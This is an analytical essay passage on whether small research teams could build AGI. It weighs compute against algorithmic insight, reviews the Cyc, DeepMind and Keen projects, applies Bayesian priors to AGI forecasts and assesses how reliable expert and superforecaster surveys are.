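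Voss and Jovanović call it extremely unlikely that language models will grow into AGI with minor enhancements, because the models don't keep learning in real time and lack robust reasoning. Byrnes thinks they will never become AGI, whatever companies add to them. One of his tests is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If language models can't do this at any size, their data centres don't give big companies much of a head start.

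Greenblatt disagrees, and his objection would hold even if language models were a dead end. The first working version of any new method is usually inefficient, so it would work on a large cluster of chips before it worked on a gaming card. Companies with large clusters could also combine the method with the language models they already have. He expects someone with far more chips to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

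Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the new method back for years after it first became impressive, and he can't see what that would be. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency could hold it back, because an early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. He thinks closing that gap would take a while.

They also disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. Byrnes cites it as a system that needed very little extra work to go from skilled human level to far above any human. Greenblatt estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times as much computation. A company with a large cluster might hardly notice the difference, but on a small team's equipment a two-week training run would grow to about one to eleven years.

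Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, at least for a team that publishes its work. A small group might keep a short algorithm secret for a while, but then it would lack the outside checks that could convince anyone to fund it.

### Three projects

Three projects that set out to build general intelligence with small teams show how the premises have held up in practice.

| Project | Team | Goal | Target | Outcome |
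|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc (from 1984) | About 50 on average | A machine with common sense that learns by reading | 1,000–2,000 person-years of work | About 30 million rules, no sign of general intelligence |
| DeepMind (from 2010) | 3 founders, several dozen staff by 2014 | "Solve intelligence" | About 20 years | Learned Atari games in 2013, then joined Google |
| Keen Technologies (from 2022) | About 6 | AGI | A prototype with "signs of life" by 2030 | A robot that plays Atari games, no AGI prototype announced |

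Lenat started Cyc because his earlier programs made promising discoveries and then stalled, which he attributed to their lack of common sense. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu as saying that once people had typed in enough knowledge, Cyc was supposed to learn by reading and then run its own scientific experiments. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much.

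Lenat's team put in about 2,000 person-years, the effort he had asked for, and wrote far more rules than he had planned. This makes Cyc an unusually good test of a small-team forecast. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence, though he adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse. In 2016, 31 years into the project, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use.

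Lenat has defenders. According to the obituary *Douglas B. Lenat*, he knew that the project could take decades or even centuries. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that machines still have to learn to represent and reason about common sense, even if nobody uses Cyc itself to do it. But a project that could take centuries gives little support to the claim that a small team could be enough.

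DeepMind did much better while it was still small. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Hassabis has since said they saw it as a twenty-year project. In December 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the company published a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels and the score. They used the same design and settings for every game. The program beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

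Playing these games was a long way from general intelligence, but the games were public and the results were numerical scores, so other researchers could try to reproduce or beat them. The program also learned several different games without anyone redesigning it, which Deep Blue could not have done. This was a small but measurable step towards generality, and OpenCog had nothing comparable three years after its founding. Google bought DeepMind the following month, reportedly for more than $400 million, and after that the company was no longer a test of what a small team could do.

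Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, is the clearest current example. *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (Dallas Innovates, 2022) reported its first funding, which he planned to spread over about ten years. An unsigned online profile, *John Carmack*, puts the team at about six. Sutton joined in 2023, and Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* says they are aiming for "a genuine AI prototype by 2030". Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", so his choice to work at a company with so little computing power is striking, though he has never said that compute can replace a good method.

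In 2025 Carmack presented a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and moves the joystick. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he thinks researchers have grown too comfortable with simulations in which the game, unlike one on a real console, waits for the program to make its move. Playing in real time is a sensible problem to work on, and Keen still has until 2030. But the robot plays the same kind of games that DeepMind's program learned twelve years earlier, and outsiders can't easily judge how far it has brought Keen towards a prototype.

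### Finding an idea and building the system

Small groups have found several of the ideas that modern AI depends on. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards and convinced much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, though they did the work at Google using its computers.

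None of these groups built the finished systems alone. Others took up their ideas, and companies spent billions of dollars developing them. A small team that finds one of Carmack's missing insights might therefore contribute something essential to AGI without building it. Carmack allows for this, saying that he might find "two super-clever things" and then join up with somebody else. This forecast is much more plausible than the one in OpenCog's roadmap, but it gives investors less reason to expect that their company will own the result.

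Building a system does get cheaper with time. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reports that a program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after $73 of training, a fall of about 600 times in seven years. He suggests a rough breakdown:

- **Cheaper hardware:** 6 times
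- **Better learning algorithms:** 5 times
- **Software tuned to the chips:** 2.5 times
- **Better training data:** 8 times

Byrnes isn't sure of the individual numbers. If they are about right, insight into how machines learn explains a fairly small part of the fall and better data explains more, which fits Hanson's view of intelligence rather well. The example also shows that a small team can afford to rebuild what a leading company built seven years ago if it uses chips, data and methods that others have developed since. To be first, the team would need to afford to build the current generation of systems.

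### What changed in 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, which is encouraging for anyone without a giant data centre. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, highlights another of his disclosures, that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer.

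At $2 an hour for each chip, a run of that size would still cost roughly $140 million, or seven times what Keen raised for a decade. But Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. If that continued, in a little under five years a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2 × 10^22, the amount in Byrnes's estimate. Byrnes doubts that such efficiency gains can keep compounding. Even if they did, the large companies would have the same gains and would use them to train better models.

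Kaplan also wrote that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with what he says about algorithms, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Even a small team that trains no large models would need chips to test its ideas.

Staffing, on the other hand, has become less of an obstacle. AI agents now write code and run experiments that would once have needed a team of programmers, so Goertzel might now need fewer than the 33 people he wanted in 2010. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison, Carmack said that AI tools would let smaller teams accomplish more in game development.

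The large companies have these agents too. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check that assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is less than half, because Anthropic would also have bought more chips to test the extra ideas.

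Tadepalli uses a simple model, which he takes from Greenblatt, to show how labour and chips work together:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI agents give a small team ten times as much research labour but no more chips. The team would progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast as before. A rival with the same amount of labour and a thousand times as much compute would still progress 1,000^0.45, or about 22, times as fast as the small team, which would need about 285 times the rival's labour to keep up. The exponents are open to doubt, but agents clearly don't help a small team catch up if its rivals have them too.

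A small team may also have less time to catch up. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naive extrapolations are often wrong, but a ten-year plan can work only if this one is much too early.

The model doesn't rule out success by a small team with a different approach, because it compares groups working on the same problem in much the same way. If Carmack or Byrnes is right, the large companies are making fast progress on something that won't lead to AGI, so their lead doesn't matter. A small team that believes this needs a result of its own, as DeepMind had in 2013, preferably one that the large companies' models can't match.

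## How much evidence an extraordinary forecast needs

The less likely the team's success was beforehand, the better such a result would have to be. The critic who challenged OpenCog in 2011 relied on the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous around 1980, but the idea is much older. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume advised anyone who hears that a dead man has come back to life to ask whether it is more likely that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that the evidence for a claim must be proportional to its strangeness.

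Sagan never specified how much evidence is extraordinary, so people can use his maxim to dismiss almost anything they find odd. Goertzel, who has also written about research on psychic powers, complained that the maxim had become a "rhetorical meme" that people repeat without thinking. His complaint about Sagan's maxim is fair, but probability theory gives Laplace's version an exact form.

### The maxim as arithmetic

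Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim, meaning the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before someone considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

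Suppose a funder thinks a team has a 1% chance of building AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 99. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The team publishes a detailed design. Most teams that will succeed would have one, but so would many that will fail. Later the team meets or misses a hard milestone it announced in advance. The table shows how each event would change the original 1% estimate.

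| Evidence | Probability if the team will succeed | Probability if it won't | Likelihood ratio | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published design | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Hard milestone met on time | 0.7 | 0.02 | 35 | 26% |
| Same milestone missed | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.3% |

The milestone is much stronger evidence than the design because hardly any team that was going to fail could meet it. An easier milestone would be much weaker evidence. OpenCog 1.0, for example, was meant to be an engine for virtual characters. If 70% of teams with the right design could release such an engine on time, and so could 50% of teams with the wrong design, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.4.

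Papers about parts of a design have a similar weakness. Multiplying their ratios is correct only if each paper adds something the others don't. If the funder gave each of ten papers a ratio of 1.5 and multiplied the ratios, she would get a combined ratio of about 58 and a 37% chance of success. But ten papers that all depend on the same untested idea about how the parts will work together are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

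A promised milestone provides no evidence until its date arrives. By the funder's numbers, the team has about a 2.7% chance of meeting the hard milestone. She should expect her estimate to fall slightly, with a small chance that it will rise a lot. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average to the 1% she started with.

When a team excuses a miss in advance, both a miss and a success become weaker evidence. Suppose the team warns that it may run short of money, and the funder accepts that even a team with the right design would meet the date only 30% of the time. A miss would then lower the chance that this team has the right design only to about 0.7%, but a success would raise it to 13%, half the earlier figure. A team can reasonably ask for this allowance if it accepts less credit for succeeding.

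To get from 1% to an even chance, the funder needs a combined ratio of 99. Mark Xu's *Strong evidence is common* points out that people meet ratios this high all the time. Someone saying "I can juggle" is very strong evidence that they can, even though most people can't.

A founder who says "I can build AGI in ten years" provides much weaker evidence than someone who says they can juggle. As Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, the weight of a claim depends on how often people make it when it is false. Hanson thought the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" was appropriate mainly for claims that people make falsely unusually often. Few people falsely say they can juggle, since anyone could test them by handing them three balls. But founders tend to be sincerely optimistic about their own projects, including the ones that fail, and nobody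 can check a ten-year forecast on the spot.

### Where the prior comes from

The 1% prior in the example was arbitrary, and a different prior can lead to a very different conclusion from the same evidence. One way to choose a prior is to look at the record of similar projects, which is short for small AGI teams. Webmind, Cyc and the original OpenCog all fell short of general intelligence, DeepMind stopped being small, and Keen still has until 2030.

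After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If three teams had failed to build AGI, the rule would give the fourth a 20% chance, which is absurd. The error comes from the rule's assumption that the first attempt has a 50% chance. If the first team's chance was 1 in 100, a corrected version of the rule gives the fourth team 1 in 103. The three failures barely change the estimate, which depends almost entirely on how hard one thought the problem was before anyone tried.

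Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, studied the same problem for the whole field. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort people were putting in and that they had not yet built AGI. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the simplest version of his model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

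Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, so Davidson replaced its 50% chance for the first year with estimates based on comparable achievements. He listed 11 major successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how often new technologies transform work and society, and how long notable mathematical conjectures remain open (an unsolved one had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year). He called all these comparisons fairly weak. His central estimate for the first year was 1 in 300, and after n years of failure the next year's chance is 1/(300 + n). From the end of 2020, this gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

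Counting researchers' work or compute instead of years raises the estimate, because both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Davidson combined the different versions, allowed somewhat for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

He concluded that decades of failure are not a good reason to consider AGI very unlikely, which weakens the common argument that people have been trying since the 1950s without success. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 as low as 1% must have thought from the beginning that it would probably take many centuries.

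The third possible source of a prior is a person's own distribution over dates. A commenter in the 2011 exchange used a graph of his to get a 12% chance of AGI within a decade, a claim he didn't find all that extraordinary. The year-by-year version of Davidson's model would have given about 3% for 2011–2020 with his central starting value, and about 9% with the highest one he thought defensible. Laplace's rule would have given 15%. The commenter's 12% was on the high side, but not outlandish, since the versions of the model that count researchers or compute can give two to four times as much as the year-by-year version.

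The commenter and the critic could have agreed about the evidence and still disagreed about the conclusion. Someone who starts at a probability of 12% needs a likelihood ratio of only about 7 to reach an even chance, while someone who starts at 1% needs 99. Calling the forecast "extraordinary" hides this difference, and the 2011 discussion might have gone better if the critic had also given a starting probability.

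Davidson's model deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, the year-by-year version gives it about a 2.6% chance of arriving in the next ten years. This might be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about AI progress since 1956, but not for anyone who has recently used an AI model. The estimate is only a prior, and by 2026 there was a great deal of evidence to update it with.

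### The field's chances and one team's

The 12% seems to have come from a forecast of when anyone would build AGI. But OpenCog's developers expected to build it themselves, so the prior for their forecast is the 12% multiplied by the chance that their team would be the one to build AGI if someone did in that decade.

Headcount gives a rough estimate of that chance, but the estimate depends on which researchers one counts. The 33 people Goertzel wanted to hire in 2010 would be 0.1% of a field of 33,000 AI researchers, or 10% of a group of 330 working directly on AGI. (These totals are illustrative too.) The team's prior is 0.012% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. Meeting the hard milestone from the example would raise its chance to about 0.4% or 30%, respectively. The funder's 1% was rather generous, since it is close to the higher prior.

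News can raise the chance that someone builds AGI within ten years while lowering the chance that a particular small team does. Suppose a large company's breakthrough raises the overall chance from 12% to 60% but reduces the small team's share of that chance from 5% to 0.5%. The team's own chance falls from 0.6% to 0.3%. The team's founder would be right to cite the breakthrough as evidence that AGI is near, but it should make investors less willing to fund his company.

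### Who has to prove what

In his August 2021 post *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky examined the common reaction that some forecasts are "too wild" to believe. He suggested that people usually react this way when a simple, relevant way of looking at the forecast makes it seem very unlikely. For instance, if a founder says his startup will be the next Google, a skeptic can reply that there may be millions of startups and almost none become anything like Google. The founder then has to explain what makes his different.

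Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of the foundation that published Davidson's report, argued that forecasts of transformative AI (AI that could bring about a radically different future) face no such burden. He thought there was about a 50% chance of it by 2060, while Davidson's model gives AGI a 13% chance by then, so he needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 7 to justify his estimate. By comparison, if one startup in a million becomes a Google, a founder needs a ratio of about a million to justify even odds of success. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky said the purpose of priors like Davidson's was basically to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof".

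This argument is convincing for forecasts about the field over several decades. It gives much less support to a small team with a ten-year plan, whose position is more like the startup founder's. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, and said this made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

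Yudkowsky (2017) objects to waiting for proof at all. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people obey fire alarms, even though most are false, because an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There might be many signs that it was close, but people would be able to dispute each one until AGI was running.

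He argues partly from cases showing that even inventors can be badly wrong about how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. An expert would say "I can't see how to do it" when a breakthrough is fifty years away, and often also when it is two years away. The statement's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and sceptics who rely on it have less evidence than they think.

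Yudkowsky's examples are selective, since he doesn't count the inventions that experts correctly thought were far away. In a comment on the essay, Sarah Constantin accepted that a secret laboratory might already have a strong AI without outsiders knowing, but said the argument "doesn't seem probabilistic enough". The absence of visible signs of AGI is at least weak evidence that it isn't close. The more likely it is that such signs would appear if AGI were close, the stronger this evidence is.

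Yudkowsky wrote that people can rarely make confident predictions about the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead. This counts against a small team's promise to deliver AGI in ten years as much as against a prediction that nobody will. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers, including a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. A funder could ask a small team the opposite question, which is to name the least impressive thing it is very confident it will do in two years that a team on the wrong track could not.

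Yudkowsky wanted people to start work on making AGI safe, and justifying that work takes less evidence than justifying belief in a particular forecast. A person can sensibly buy fire insurance without thinking the house will probably burn down. Similarly, a 10% chance of AGI within a decade might be plenty to justify preparing for it, but it wouldn't help much in deciding which team deserves money to build it.

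Grace (2021) emphasises the social part of Yudkowsky's prediction, that no event would make it clearly acceptable, rather than embarrassing, to be alarmed about AGI. That part has held up less well, since by 2026 many people were openly forecasting superintelligence within a few years. But his prediction that the signs would remain arguable has been right so far. Informed people still disagreed about how close superintelligence was even after a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, attributes such disagreements to the lack of a broadly shared view of what entitles someone to make a claim about the future.

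Some critics ask for more than a forecaster could provide. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, whom Häggström (2026) discusses in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, calls it "completely baseless" to say that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. She argues that nobody can specify exactly which operations machines would have to carry out to build machines smarter than us, because if people knew that, they would have built them already. Häggström objects that by this standard nobody could ever have forecast an invention. He quotes Nassim Taleb's example of a Stone Age thinker who has to predict the wheel in a report for the tribe's planner. The thinker could do so only if he already knew what a wheel was, and therefore how to build one.

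Häggström is right about forecasts for the field, which can rest on trends and on what existing systems can do. Hattiangadi's demand is fairer when made of a team that says it already has the design. OpenCog's developers said they needed no major conceptual breakthrough, so a critic could reasonably ask them which operations would produce general intelligence and how they knew.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes a more moderate position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He considers what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, become far more capable than any human soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly. Williams calls himself sympathetic to "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people can.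 One of its main reasons for doubt is a low prior. As he puts it, "Crazy things rarely happen", and these forecasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history.

But he knows of no conclusive argument against the forecasters, and grants that their record on capabilities seems better than that of many of their critics. He therefore thinks sceptics have to accept that the forecasters might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He argues that the case for scepticism shows, at most, that the forecasters are wrong about speed and scale. The strongest sceptical arguments are compatible with the forecasters' view of the direction in which AI is heading.

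This division seems sensible, because a low prior for a sudden transformation is compatible with strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable and more general. But the small teams of the 2000s and 2010s deserve only limited credit for being right about the direction. Goertzel believed in machines with general intelligence when most AI researchers were working on narrower problems, and the field has since moved toward his view. That shift would probably have happened whether or not CogPrime was a good design, so the likelihood ratio it provides for the design is close to 1.

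## What expert opinion is worth as evidence

Few people can judge a design like CogPrime, so funders and journalists often ask what experts think. An expert's date for AGI is useful evidence only if the expert would probably give a different date if AGI were nearer or further away. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is useless even when it happens to be right. Similarly, if AI researchers said "about twenty years" whatever the state of the field, their forecast would have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it should not change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

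### When experts are reliable

In a 1992 comparison of professions, the psychologist James Shanteau found that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to make good judgements, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists tended to make poor ones. He attributed the difference largely to the work. The reliable experts saw similar cases again and again, soon found out whether they had been right, and could break a problem into parts. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, similarly concluded that people can develop good intuitions in a field that is regular enough to predict, if they get plenty of practice and prompt feedback.

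If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Nobody can check an AGI forecaster this way, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Someone who made a ten-year forecast in 2011 had to wait until 2021 for a single result.

Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and scenarios, and concluded that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate any of them. They add that AI systems soon reach the top of most benchmarks, that outsiders cannot continuously track what the newest AI models can do, and that influential forecasting models lack independent validation. They therefore advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and not to plan around a particular date.

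Breaking the problem into parts helps only a little. A forecaster can separately estimate how fast compute is growing, how fast algorithms are improving, and how much compute and algorithmic progress AGI would require. Forecasters have good data on compute and some on algorithms, but none on AGI's requirements, which affect the date just as much.

AI researchers get quick feedback on whether their experiments work. This makes them better at building AI, but not necessarily at predicting when someone will build artificial general intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) warns that its respondents are experts in AI research and may lack forecasting skill.

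### Early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. They had some reason for confidence, since their program, the Logic Theorist, had recently proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. But a computer didn't beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

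In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

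Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain their mistakes. But famous failures are a biased sample, because people remember the forecasts that turned out absurd.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a broader collection of predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it in roughly 15 to 25 years, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet come. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the predictions of 62 experts were indistinguishable from those of 33 non-experts.

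The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the dataset had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, which had "expert authority" as one possible entry. This method would have classed an expert who had built a model as a non-expert, and could have classed a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion as an expert. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession, those working on AGI gave substantially earlier dates than other AI researchers.

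The correction removes a popular argument that experts know no more than anyone else about when AGI will arrive. It doesn't establish that they know more, since one group can be more optimistic than another without being more accurate. It also leaves the cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years away, which looks a lot like forecasters giving the same interval whatever the year. A prediction of twenty years was wrong in 1969, though one made in 2009 may turn out to be right.

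### People who build AI

People who work on AGI have thought hard about how to build it, but they presumably chose the work because they think it can succeed. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI and published the results in 2011. One milestone they asked about was passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing it by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. A strong majority favoured designs that integrate several approaches, as CogPrime does.

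These answers give little support to OpenCog's roadmap, which came out the same year as the published survey and scheduled human-level AGI for 2019–2021. People sympathetic to AGI, and to designs like CogPrime, saw only about a one in ten chance that a machine would even pass the Turing test by then.

The survey also asked how $100 billion of extra funding would change respondents' forecasts, although a typing error meant that some respondents read $1 billion. Their dates typically moved by only a few years. Goertzel blames a lack of money for missing his predicted dates, but his fellow enthusiasts thought that far more money than he ever asked for would make only a modest difference.

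Around 2012, Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, rather than when it would get there. Most of the dozen or so who answered estimated 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Hanson's question has an advantage because it asks about the past, and about a subject the researcher has watched closely for years. But researchers can't say what percentage of the way to human-level AI they have come without knowing the total distance, so their answers still depend on a guess about how much work remains. The extrapolation also assumes a constant pace. Since AlexNet appeared in 2012, computer vision and language processing have advanced much faster than 5% or 10% every twenty years.

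Many of the people building the most capable AI work at large companies, and they expect rapid progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys by Anthropic in which 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

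Some of the gap may come from better information. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, employees will see evidence that outside experts can't.

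However, employees also have a financial interest in their company's success, and people who think AI is about to stall are less likely to join an AI company. Among the 25 researchers, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Either better information or self-selection could explain this difference.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveying the whole research field avoids choosing only enthusiasts. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, it emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15% (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that this rate is respectable for such a large survey. The invitation didn't mention AI risk, and only about 10% of respondents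 had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

The survey is probably a decent guide to what published AI researchers think, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. For example, the survey's 50% date was 2047 for HLMI, which concerns every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Grace originally meant "task" to be general enough to include whole occupations. AI Impacts also assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have been similar. Most of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the questions themselves.

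Grace and colleagues don't know exactly what caused the difference. The respondents who got the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

Even with the same definition, the answers depended on the form of the question. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI by set years put it 34 years away.

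The forecast date also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median respondent instead of averaging everyone's probabilities. This gave a 50% date of 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better method, but the earlier averaging was also a judgement call. An honest reporter could therefore cite the same survey in support of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

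None of the three dates shows how much the researchers disagreed. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. At least one of these groups was badly wrong about the probability, and we can't tell which from a survey.

The surveys respond to events. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then jumped to 2047 in the year after ChatGPT's release. This responsiveness counts in the surveys' favor, but such a large shift in one year means the estimate was never very firm.

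The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, took place in December 2024 and came out in 2026. In mathematics, however, the respondents' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. These are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

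AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. It argues that they are still worth collecting because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guesses. This is a good reason to run the survey, but not to treat the 2047 forecast as a measurement.

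### Forecasters with a record

Superforecasters have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, which gives them a measured record that AI researchers lack. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of superforecasters and AI experts from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

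The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

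As worded, the panel's forecast was of when more than half its own members would agree that AGI existed. Arguments about whether a system qualifies could add another delay between AGI's arrival and that agreement.

A funder could use these forecasts as a rough starting point. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall, which implies somewhat less than 20% for the next ten years. If a small team has a 5% chance of being the one to build AGI, given that someone does in that time, its overall chance is below 1%. A funder who thinks the experts are too cautious might double or triple that figure, but would still need strong evidence from the team itself.

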